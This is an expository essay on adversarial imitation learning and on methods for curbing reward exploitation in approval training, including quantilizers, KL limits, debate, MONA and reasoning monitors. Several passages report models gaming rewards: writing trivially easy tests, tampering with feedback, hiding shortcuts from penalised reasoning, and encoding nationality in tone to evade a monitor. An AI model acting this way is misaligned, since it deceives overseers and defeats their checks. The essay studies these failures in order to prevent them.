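Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives an example in which Hugh, a human, is teaching an AI called Arthur to play a video game. Hugh sometimes collects a star, which Arthur can't learn to do. Eva, which is trained to tell the two apart, may learn the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. If so, Arthur chases stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score some other way. Hugh responds by looking at Eva's rule and no longer collecting stars, so Eva has to find another difference when it trains again.

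If Eva trains only against Arthur's latest strategy, the two can cycle, with Arthur returning to tricks that Eva has forgotten. Christiano suggests training Eva against all of Arthur's strategies so far. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar precaution for language models: keeping the student's old responses in the discriminator's training data.

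### When the game gets stuck

Christiano lists three ways for the game to settle:

- Eva can't tell Hugh and Arthur apart. Hugh always succeeds, and Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, so Arthur must be succeeding too.
- Hugh can't find a way to do the task that looks like Arthur's.
- Arthur can't find a way to look like Hugh.

Teaching fails only when Hugh and Arthur are both stuck, because otherwise one can still move closer to the other. Christiano uses this to define what the game can teach. Suppose Eva learns to sort the ways of doing a task into a set H, which look like Hugh's, and a set A, which look like Arthur's. Arthur won't learn the task if Hugh can't learn any of the ways in A and Arthur can't learn any of the ways in H. If Eva can't learn a split for which both are true, then the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do the task.

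An agent limited to the abilities Hugh and Arthur share can be much less capable than either of them. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but that agent can't move at all.

The intersection depends on what Eva sees. If Eva saw only where each of them ended up, walking and crawling would look the same, and the intersection could include crossing the room. So a developer can enlarge the intersection by showing Eva less, but Eva will also miss more. For the medical chatbot, it might make sense to hide spelling and layout from Eva, but not doses.

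### Stacking blocks slowly

The block-stacking robot can stack only slowly, so under many measures its best imitation of a fast stacker is to copy the fast stacker's occasional collapses. In the game, Eva soon learns that slow stacks are Arthur's. Hugh starts stacking slowly too, so Arthur's slow stacks pass for his. Eva would now recognize a collapse as Arthur's, because Hugh is supposed to succeed every time.

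A real Hugh will still slip, and he may not always remember to go slowly. Say he drops the pile in 5% of trials, stacks slowly in a share s of them, and stacks fast in the rest. If the robot can only stack slowly or fail, then the policy with the lowest KL divergence from Hugh's, robot first, stacks slowly this often:

$$\frac{s}{s + 0.05}$$

With no slow demonstrations, the robot never stacks. If Hugh stacks slowly in 20% of trials, the robot stacks in 80% of its own, and if he does so in 95%, the robot stacks in 95%. Ordinary fine-tuning gives almost the same proportions. The demonstrator therefore doesn't have to give up the fast method completely, as long as copyable successes are much more common than copyable failures.

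The doctor might do the equivalent of stacking slowly by warning that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, but leaving out the exact percentage of patients who bleed, which the chatbot may never have learned.

### Who can Arthur still fool?

Christiano's safety argument is that the game never rewards anyone for an effect on the world. Arthur's score depends only on Eva's guess, and Hugh makes all the decisions about how to achieve the task. A catastrophic action would also help Eva tell Arthur from Hugh, provided she could recognise it, because Hugh would be very unlikely to take one.

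Once the system is in use, Arthur usually acts without interruption. Occasionally, the system pauses before Arthur's action takes effect, and Hugh works out what he would do without seeing what Arthur chose. Because Hugh doesn't see Arthur's answer, Arthur gains nothing by making it persuasive, unlike a model in approval training. The developer also always knows who wrote each answer, whereas a doctor can be wrong about whether an answer is right.

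But Arthur still earns points by fooling Eva. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language-model version of Arthur and Eva. A discriminator learned to score answers from a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, above answers from a smaller student, and the student used reinforcement learning to raise its score. When the researchers froze the discriminator, which made it an ordinary reward model, the student was gaming it within about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens quite unlike the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

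When the discriminator kept learning, the method raised a 14-billion-parameter student's score from 50.0 to 52.1, as graded by GPT-4o. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers reached 50.6, and the teacher itself scored 51.7. The student and discriminator both needed a warm-up on the teacher's answers first. Without the discriminator's warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter student did no better than with ordinary fine-tuning.

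This is adversarial imitation without Hugh, though, since GPT-5-Chat never changed how it answered. In a toy experiment, the adversarial student concentrated on the parts of the teacher's behaviour that it could copy, while the fine-tuned student tried to copy everything. Concentrating this way helps if the parts the student can copy are good. But the block-stacking robot can copy only the collapse from a fast stacker, so a better Eva would not help until Hugh slowed down.

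Eva also has to be able to recognise success. If Hugh gives a real bleeding rate and Arthur invents one, an Eva without a drug reference will find both numbers plausible. The discriminator that misses a copied picture has the same problem. It is a serious problem in the hard case, because the overseer can't reliably recognise success either, and somebody has to build an Eva that can.

Hugh has to understand Eva well enough to know what to change. If Eva is very simple, he can read her weights directly. With a large network, he needs detailed feedback on each attempt, a model designed to be transparent, or explanations from Eva. Other AI tools can help him look like Arthur. In the video game, for example, he might tell an AI-controlled character which points to move to and let the AI choose the movements between them.

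Even if all this works, Arthur learns to do only what both he and Hugh can do. To go further, Hugh would have to give demonstrations with the help of AI assistants, and together they may soon be too capable for Arthur to copy. This problem led Christiano and Ought away from imitative amplification. Christiano was less sure how often bootstrapping with AI assistants would work here than for ordinary approval-directed agents.

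### A robot teacher that changed its habits

The closest working example comes from a 2026 robotics contest. In *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe their entry, Team Friday, which came second of 16 with an overall score of 0.947, against 0.430 for the organisers' baseline. The hardest of the five simulated tasks was inserting letter-shaped pegs into slots with about 4 mm of clearance.

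Their teacher was a script that could read the exact position of everything in the simulator. Each task had its own small student network, which received only a camera image from the robot's hand, the joint positions and which version of the task to do. The network had no memory. It predicted 32 actions at a time and carried out 8 before getting new inputs.

The teacher almost always succeeded, but the student often failed. The team traced the failures to violations of two conditions that a teacher has to meet. First, the teacher must take the same action in situations that look the same to the student. Second, its method must leave enough margin for error to still work from the slightly wrong positions the student gets into.

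The teacher sometimes waited 13 to 25 steps for things to settle, which broke the condition about what the student can see. A student that stopped where the teacher had waited saw an image labelled "hold" in the training data, so it held, saw the same image and held again. One letter-insertion network failed all 240 of its trials, typically because it held a correctly placed peg until time ran out. The team limited waits to 3 steps and had the teacher release the peg as soon as it was in place.

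In the switch-pressing task, the teacher always began its push 4 cm above the switch, so the student learned to push down 4 cm instead of pushing until it reached the switch. If it started 10 mm off, it finished 11 mm off and missed. The team varied the starting height between 2.5 and 7 cm, which forced the student to judge the distance from the image. With this change and shorter pauses, successes rose from 439 to 497 in 500 trials, although the new dataset was also twice as large.

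The teacher also had to show the student how to recover from errors that the teacher itself never made. The team staged some of these errors, and in other trials let the student work until it got into trouble and the teacher took over. At first, these takeovers taught the student a new bad habit. The teacher raised the gripper 2 cm before continuing, but in ordinary demonstrations lowered it straight down, so the student hovered at the height where the two movements cancelled out.

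These are the successive versions for letter insertion:

| Training episodes | What changed in the demonstrations | Successes in 80 local trials | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,541 | Plain demonstrations | 13 | – |
| 4,067 | Off-centre grasps, staged errors, takeovers | 34 | 0.442 |
| 3,818 | Short pauses, prompt release, more varied descents | 61 | – |
| 5,358 | Takeovers continue from the current height | 71 | 0.817 |
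| 9,674 | Release only once the peg is in place, more takeovers | – | 0.875 |

The network stayed the same from the second row on. The official score rose from 0.44 to 0.82 with 32% more data, and local successes rose from 34 to 61 with 6% less data, so the amount of data can't explain most of the improvement. The last increase, to 0.88, used 81% more data.

The team worked entirely in simulation and found every problem by hand. It also made several fixes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In Christiano's terms, the team did Eva's job by watching failures and then rewrote Hugh, which was a script here and therefore much easier to edit than a doctor's habits.

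### Teachers that know too much

The adjustment can also be automatic. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained a teacher and a student together and subtracted a penalty from the teacher's reward wherever the student couldn't match its actions:

$$r(s,a) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}})$$

In one task, the teacher could see a safe path through a maze of lava, but the student couldn't tell path from lava. With the penalty, the teacher learned to walk around the maze, and the student followed. In another, a robot arm stopped blocking the student's view of a drawer handle, and the student's success rate rose from 61% to 88%. For a drone avoiding obstacles, the rate rose only from 38% to 46%. The teachers had succeeded almost every time even without the penalty, so their success rates didn't show that students couldn't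 copy them.

Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, use a simpler example. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the right door earns a reward of 1, and listening for the tiger first reduces the reward by 0.1. A teacher that knows the tiger's location never listens, so a student that copies the teacher doesn't listen either. The student picks a door at random and earns 0.5 on average, when listening first would have earned 0.9. Their method makes the teacher act more like the student whenever the student falls too far behind, but keeps the teacher slightly ahead, because the student would learn little from copying what it already does.

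Doctors who write demonstrations for a chatbot often have information about a patient that the chatbot won't have. A doctor who remembers that a patient takes warfarin doesn't ask about it, and a chatbot that copies her learns not to ask. She can fix this by asking anyway, or by writing demonstrations using only the information the chatbot will have.

### Rewriting the reasoning for language models

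With language models, the nearest equivalent of a cooperative Hugh is a teacher that learns to explain things to a particular student. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher both the problem and the correct solution, and asked it only for an explanation that connects them. Its reward was

$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

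The first term is high when the student, given the explanation, assigns a high probability to the correct solution. The second measures how far the explanation strays from what the student might have written after seeing only the question, and λ sets its weight. The second term keeps the teacher from simply repeating the solution, because every step has to be one the student could plausibly have taken. This is close to asking Hugh to give demonstrations that look like Arthur's own behavior.

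A 7-billion-parameter student trained on these explanations averaged 49.5 on three maths and science tests, up from 39.2 before training. Training it the same way on reasoning from far larger models gave 46.6. A 32-billion-parameter student also did slightly better with the small teacher, scoring 73.2 against 71.5. The method depends on having correct solutions, because the first term would equally reward a convincing explanation of a wrong one.

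In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) kept a strong model's answers but replaced its reasoning. A generator learned to write reasoning in the style of Qwen, the student's own model family, and a critic learned to distinguish the generated reasoning from real Qwen reasoning. With Claude Fable 5's answers held fixed, the new reasoning raised the student's scores on two coding tests from 64.6 to 68.3 and from 52.4 to 59.5. This evidence is weaker because Wang ran each setting only once and the paper promotes a data service built on the method. At one earlier checkpoint, the student with Fable's own reasoning was about 10 points ahead on one test. Wang also found that a critic smaller than the generator learned superficial shortcuts and gave the generator nothing useful to learn from, which is a warning for anyone building an Eva.

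A developer can also keep the expert's reasoning only as far as the student can follow it. At each step of an expert solution, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Templates*, had the student try to finish the problem several times from that point. When its success rate dropped sharply, they discarded the rest and let the student finish in its own way, keeping the result only if it reached the expert's answer. These are average scores on seven tests, for students that learned from long solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model:

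| Student's parameters | Before training | Full expert solutions | Adapted solutions | Examples that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 27.9 | 19.2 | 28.1 | 34% |
| 1.5B | 44.4 | 33.7 | 44.6 | 73% |
| 3B | 50.4 | 43.7 | 51.5 | 76% |

Adapting the solutions prevented a lot of damage but taught the students very little they couldn't already do. The share of examples that survived is a rough measure of the intersection's size, and for the smallest student that share was only about a third.

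The simplest approach is to mix demonstrations. Li and colleagues, who found that small students did better with short solutions, also tested a mixture of one long solution to every four short ones. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9 with the mixture, 2.5 points more than with short solutions alone. Mixing solutions from a large and a small teacher in the same proportion gave 45.8, about 6 points more than either teacher alone.

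Shorter demonstrations aren't always copyable, though. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) made teachers by blending the weights of two models, one that reasons at length and one that answers briefly, in six proportions. They used three pairs of models and three students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. In 41 of the 54 combinations, the student scored lower than before training. Even with the briefest teacher from each pair, the student got worse in six of nine cases, although every solution it learned from was correct.

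### Correcting the model's own attempts

All these methods change what the demonstrations contain. Another approach, based on the DAgger algorithm, lets the expert work as usual but has them respond to situations that the learner gets into.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained agents to fix bugs in real software. At each turn, either the student or a stronger teacher was chosen at random to act, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. Whichever one acted, the student trained on what the teacher would have done. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing, a 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% of tasks, compared with 22.9% after ordinary imitation, and an 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4%.

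In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the student start each task and switched to an expert at a random point in the first 30 turns. They trained the student only on the expert's part, and only if the finished program passed its tests. In one case the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert found and fixed it. A 7-billion-parameter student trained this way solved 14% more tasks than one trained by ordinary imitation, and a 32-billion-parameter student solved 13% more.

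They too had trouble with stalling. Some attempts passed every test but included long stretches in which the agent kept rereading the same files. Training on these attempts badly damaged the student, so they removed any attempt that repeated an identical action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row.

Corrections like these wouldn't have taught the block-stacking robot, since it still couldn't have copied an expert who took over and stacked the blocks in 3 seconds. They help a learner that can do what the expert does but doesn't know what to do after its own mistakes.

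| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Team Friday; Messikommer and colleagues; Cetin and colleagues | How the demonstrator does or explains the task |
| Wang; Wu and colleagues | The text of the demonstration, after the expert has finished |
| Li and colleagues (long and short solutions) | Which demonstrations the student sees |
| Li, Qiang and colleagues; Lauffer and colleagues | The situations in which the expert demonstrates |
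| Chi and colleagues | Only the loss, through a discriminator |

### Steps for the doctor and the developer

None of these experiments had a human demonstrator who adapted to a model, so a developer who wants to try this with the doctor has to piece a procedure together:

1. Record how well the chatbot does before any training. Then fine-tune it on the doctor's ordinary answers and collect its own answers to new questions.
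2. Show a discriminator, and a few people, pairs of answers by the doctor and the chatbot. Ask which is which and what gave it away.
3. Go through these clues with the doctor and decide which ones matter to the patient. A favourite phrase doesn't, but a question about kidney disease may.
4. Have her answer again without the clues that don't matter, using only information the chatbot will have. Steps she normally takes in her head should go on the page.
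5. Ask a second doctor to check that the new answers are still good, since it's easy to drop something important while trying to be easy to copy.
6. Let the chatbot begin some consultations and have the doctor take over partway through. She should carry on as she does in her other demonstrations.
7. Retrain the chatbot and the discriminator, keep the chatbot's old answers in the discriminator's training data, and repeat.
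8. Test the chatbot on whole consultations and compare its decisions with the doctor's, because a model can sound right and decide wrongly, as the fine-tuned customers in TRACER did.

Some tasks will still lie outside the intersection. The clearest sign is that the only clues left are ones the chatbot can't learn to reproduce and the doctor can't give up without giving worse advice. Other signs are easier to measure. The chatbot may score lower after training than before, whatever the style of the demonstrations, or the developer may have to throw away most of the demonstrations because the chatbot can't reach the right answer from any point in them. Its success rate may also drop sharply at the same step every time, such as weighing the risk of a clot against the risk of a bleed.

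If the model fails badly at one step, the doctor at least knows where to divide the task. She can keep demonstrating how to collect the patient's history and drug list, and she can make the decision about clots and bleeding herself.

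## Limiting what approval training can exploit

Some steps have no demonstration that the chatbot can copy, and the doctor won't have time to do them all herself. A developer who uses approval training for those steps can still limit the damage by keeping the model close to an imitator, correcting the score, removing the reward for influencing the rater, or giving the rater more information.

### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

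Developers already penalise drift from the base policy, measured by KL divergence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduces a stricter limit, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. Taylor was concerned about agents that maximise a score that leaves out something people care about. An agent that only has to make money on the stock market, for example, has no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. For the medical chatbot, the trusted distribution might be the answers the doctor would give.

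*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) writes out the quantilizer's distribution Q in full. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution P. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x P(x)\,c(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{P}[c]}{q}$$

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the doctor's. If the doctor gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 cases, the quantilizer gives one at most once in 100 cases, however highly dangerous answers score.

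A limit on KL divergence allows a much larger increase in the probability of a rare, dangerous answer than the quantilizer's cap does. This quantilizer's KL divergence from the doctor is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, but another policy within the same limit could give the dangerous answer 57% of the time. KL divergence averages over answers, so a policy can make one rare answer far more likely and stay within the limit, whereas the quantilizer's cap applies to each answer separately.

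Best-of-N selection has a similar cap. If the chatbot writes 100 answers and a reward model picks one, a dangerous answer can be picked only if it is among the 100, so selection makes it at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the chatbot wrote only one answer.

The choice of q matters a lot. In an earlier example, the chatbot's base policy gave wrong answers 20% of the time, and 1% of those were convincing enough to outscore every correction. Approval training at an optimisation pressure of β = 4 raised the wrong answers to 99.8%. A quantilizer that starts from the same base policy does much better unless q is very small:

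| Fraction kept, q | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 20% |
| 0.002 | 100% |

Mild selection removes ordinary mistakes, which score badly, while convincing mistakes stay rare. Stronger selection leaves little except convincing mistakes. Mild selection works only when right answers are far more common than convincing mistakes. On a hard question where 1% of answers are right, 9% are convincing mistakes and the rest are obviously wrong, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is wrong 90% of the time, just like the fully trained model.

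The cap also weakens as a conversation gets longer. If the chatbot quantilizes each of ten messages separately with q = 0.01, a harmful consultation could become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely, so the cap would offer no real protection. To keep the cap at 100 times, the developer would have to sample and rank whole consultations.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts the intuition that gaming a reward takes more optimisation than doing the task. But it predicts that a general limit on optimisation would reduce performance too much, because it would restrict good plans along with bad ones.

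*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. It also asks where the trusted distribution comes from, which is difficult to answer in the hard case because the developer has no good imitation of the doctor.

### When the imitator isn't sure

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a policy close to an imitator may do little to guarantee that it stays close to the person being imitated. Suppose a doctor never recommends a certain dangerous dose, but the imitator does 0.5% of the time. The imitator is only 0.005 nats from the doctor by the measure that imitation training uses. A policy that also recommends the dose 0.5% of the time is at zero distance from the imitator, but it is infinitely far from the doctor when the distance is measured with the policy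 first. If the policy were allowed to move 5.3 nats from the imitator, it could recommend the dose every time.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, in one idealised case, more demonstrations hardly help to solve this. Their imitator is a perfect Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of the doctor's behaviour. It favours short explanations, halving the initial weight for each extra bit of length. One explanation is that she will act as she always has. Another is that she will do so until some new event E, such as the withdrawal of a common drug, and then do whatever scores highest. Until E happens, both explanations fit the demonstrations equally well.

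If it takes Δ extra bits to describe the switch, the imitator gives the odd explanation at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the normal one. A policy that waits for E and then pursues a near-maximal score therefore satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) \le \Delta \text{ bits} \approx 0.69\,\Delta \text{ nats}$$

The bits have to describe the scoring rule, the event and the target score, all of which may be simple. New demonstrations help only by using up simple events that haven't happened yet, and the simplest remaining event gets more complex extremely slowly.

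Nobody can build that predictor, so the team also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an ordinary language model. The researchers started with an agent that behaved like Mixtral and trained it to write the teacher's side of a chat, while Mixtral wrote the student's side. The agent received more reward when a separate model rated the student's replies as positive. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per chat.

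The agent learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send them too, which counted as neutral and earned half marks. Starting this pattern used much of the allowance, but continuing it used little, because untrained Mixtral also predicts another empty message after several in a row. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose untrained Mixtral's over the agent's 84.7% of the time with an allowance of 10 nats and 88.7% with 20 nats.

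An allowance of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the imitator would show it once in about 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps responding with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model that imitates them. They advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. A drift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 15 nats over a 300-token answer, enough to turn a one-in-three-million answer into a certainty.

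A silent teacher is unhelpful but not dangerous, and the results come from three successful runs at each KL limit. They make it plausible that the penalty fails as the theorem describes, but don't show that it does in current assistants. The penalty is still better than some alternatives, such as a cap on total variation distance, which would let a policy put as much probability as the cap allows on an answer that even a perfect copy of the doctor would never give. A finite KL limit rules out any such answer.

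Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the doctor and gives each answer the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\nu_{\alpha}(y) = \min_{\nu \,\in\, \text{plausible models}} \nu(y)$$

Here α sets how unlikely a model has to be before it drops out of the set. Suppose three models give the dangerous dose probabilities of 0, 0.1% and 0.5%. The cautious imitator uses the lowest, 0, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from it can recommend the dose. If they give the usual warning 93%, 95% and 97% of the time, it uses 93%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the chatbot asks the doctor for help.

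If the set includes a correct model of the doctor, a system that stays close to the cautious imitator stays at least as close to the doctor. In theory the requests for help also become rare, and a medical service that already refers difficult cases to doctors could tolerate them. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and the team hesitates to trust a small collection of models as a substitute where a mistake could be catastrophic.

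### Subtracting the reward for agreement

If the developer knows which behaviour the score wrongly favours, they can change the score. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with a user's false claim. Their aim is to stop training from making agreement more common while otherwise changing the trained policy as little as possible. The penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

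where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its corrections, and r is the reward.

When a patient says ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the chatbot's base policy agrees 20% of the time, and each agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than each correction. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then e^(0.5β), so the penalty is 0.5 for any β. With the penalty, both kinds of answer score the same, and agreement stays at 20% after training. Without it, agreement would rise to 65% at β = 4. The penalty doesn't reduce the sycophancy already present in the base policy.

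The penalty also doesn't change which agreeing answers training favors, because it lowers all their scores by the same amount. Suppose 1% of agreeing answers are convincing enough to score 3 more than a correction, and the others score 0.5 less. At β = 4, the formula gives a penalty of about 1.85, which again keeps agreement at 20%. But the convincing answers still score higher than the other agreeing answers, and after training they make up nearly all of that 20%. Convincing errors have risen from 0.2% of all answers to nearly 20%, while the developer sees no change in the rate of agreement.

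To apply the penalty, the developer needs an agreement detector, such as another language model or a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit and that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. If the detector misses 5% of agreeing answers because they are vague, then with the simple 0.5 gap and a penalty of 0.5, agreement rises to 25% at β = 4 and 68% at β = 10. At β = 10, most of the agreeing answers are vague.

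The developer also has to know that the user's claim is false. Suppose a patient is right and the chatbot would have agreed 80% of the time. If the reward is otherwise neutral, a mistaken penalty of 0.5 at β = 4 cuts agreement to 35%.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test their formula in training. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. They also suggest using one penalty for all prompts, since calculating one for each would take too much computation.

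### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Another option is to take human approval out of the score. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, adapt a method for surveys called the Bayesian truth serum. The model answers the same true-or-false question many times, with the same user pressing the same view. Each response contains an answer and a guess at how many of the other responses will say "true". An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

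$$\text{information score} = \ln\frac{\text{actual share of the group giving this answer}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the guesses. A further term rewards accurate guesses.

Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true. Six of ten responses give in and four say "false", but all ten include a prediction that only 25% would say "false". Each "false" response scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and each of the other six scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, so the honest answer scores higher even though it is in the minority.

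On the team's true-or-false benchmark, the model switched answers under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method did better than one of three existing methods and about as well as the other two, even though all three trained on correct answers and it didn't. It also used considerably more computing power. Without the reward for accurate guesses, the improvement disappeared. But a related scoring rule that doesn't require guesses also worked, so the team suspects that the improvement comes from giving rarer answers a larger reward.

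The score depends only on the answer and the guess, so arguing persuasively doesn't raise it. For the same reason, the method can't judge a whole consultation, where the quality of the explanation matters. The method also rewards the model for honestly reporting what it has learned, so the chatbot's answer will still be wrong if it has learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin.

### Removing the gain from influence over time

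Approval training can also reward a model for influencing the rater's later ratings. Suppose the chatbot can open a consultation with a useful question, which the doctor rates 0.6, or a flattering remark, which she rates 0.5. The flattery puts her in a good mood, so she rates the next answer 0.9 instead of 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the ratings, so it favors flattery (1.4) over the question (1.2). The one-step training in *MONA* credits the opening message only with its own rating, so it favors the question (0.6) over flattery (0.5).

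The paper tests this on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then a program to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its programs earned high rewards but did badly on proper tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs, although both methods used the same scores.

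The overseer has to judge each step by how good it looks in advance. When the researchers instead rated a step by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result, the cheating came back. The paper doesn't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it would also stop a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

Decoupled approval, in which the overseer rates a different action from the one the model takes, deals with influence inside a single step. Uesato and colleagues tested it in a simulated world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks recorded the agent's feedback, so the agent could push the blocks to improve its own score. These are results for the best version of each method:

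| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| One-step approval of a different action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Optimising one step at a time produced most of the improvement, and decoupling removed most of the remaining excess. Uesato and colleagues caution that how much each method contributes will depend on the task, since one-step training is enough only if the agent doesn't come across a chance to tamper while doing its job.

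Neither method removes the reward for one persuasive answer. To see why, split the doctor's rating of answer k into its real quality u, the extra approval b that its wording wins, and the effect c of whatever the chatbot actually did:

$$\text{recorded rating} = u(k) + b(k) + c$$

Decoupling stops c from favouring any answer, but it does not change b. If a wrong answer has u = 0.3 and b = 0.5, and a plain correct one has u = 0.6 and b = 0, the wrong answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6, even if the chatbot never sends it to a patient. The MONA paper notes that its agent also has an incentive to convince a rater that an action will turn out well, and that letting the agent explain itself can make this worse.

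### Two advisers who disagree

To reduce b itself, the developer has to help the overseer see through a persuasive answer. One way is to have a second model criticise the answer. But the overseer may find the criticism just as hard to judge, so the first model should be able to reply. This leads to debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they couldn't read (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). Models that had read the story argued over three rounds and could quote passages, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the text. In debates, two models argued for different answers. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The total length was the same in both conditions. People chose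 correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help.

The experiments with AI judges are more relevant to approval training. When Khan and colleagues selected the single adviser's arguments for persuasiveness, the judge's accuracy fell, because the selection helped wrong advisers more than right ones. When they made both debaters more persuasive, accuracy rose. Persuasive skill helped the debater with the true answer more, presumably because the story contained better evidence for it. If this also holds for human overseers, the persuasive skill that makes approval dangerous helps them judge correctly when they use debate.

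Debate also helped human judges in later studies, though their accuracy was lower. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed factual claims correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate, and every type of judge, human or AI, did better with debate than with a single adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also measured what people believed beforehand. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only about 9 points higher.

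A single adviser may also do worse in these experiments than in practice because, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out, some studies make the adviser defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen. If people were right 95% of the time with a correct adviser and 61% with a wrong one, the average would match Khan and colleagues' 78%. With an adviser that was free to choose and chose correctly 90% of the time, people would then be right about 92% of the time, above the 88% for debate. But approval training depends heavily on what happens when the model is wrong, and in those cases nobody challenges a lone adviser's answer for the overseer.

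Debate also needs evidence that the overseer can check. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Debaters can quote a drug reference for the question about warfarin, but there may be nothing decisive to quote for a patient with a rare combination of illnesses, and the doctor would again be comparing two persuasive arguments. Debate may also help less outside reading tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that earlier work with weak judges and stronger debaters in maths, coding and logic found smaller gains over a single adviser.

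### Reading the reasoning without scoring it

An overseer could also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If the chatbot writes that it is guessing a citation, the doctor knows to check it. But if that remark lowers the chatbot's score, the chatbot can raise its score by leaving the remark out.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the open mentions would have thought the training was going well. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

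A model may hide its reasons even without such a penalty. In another of the MONA paper's experiments, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made each loan decision from the rewritten version alone. Nationality helped predict the right decision, so under ordinary reinforcement learning the model learned to convey it through tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. The researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty so that it rewarded such mentions, and the model still used tone, which suggests that the reward for correct decisions was enough to teach it to do so.

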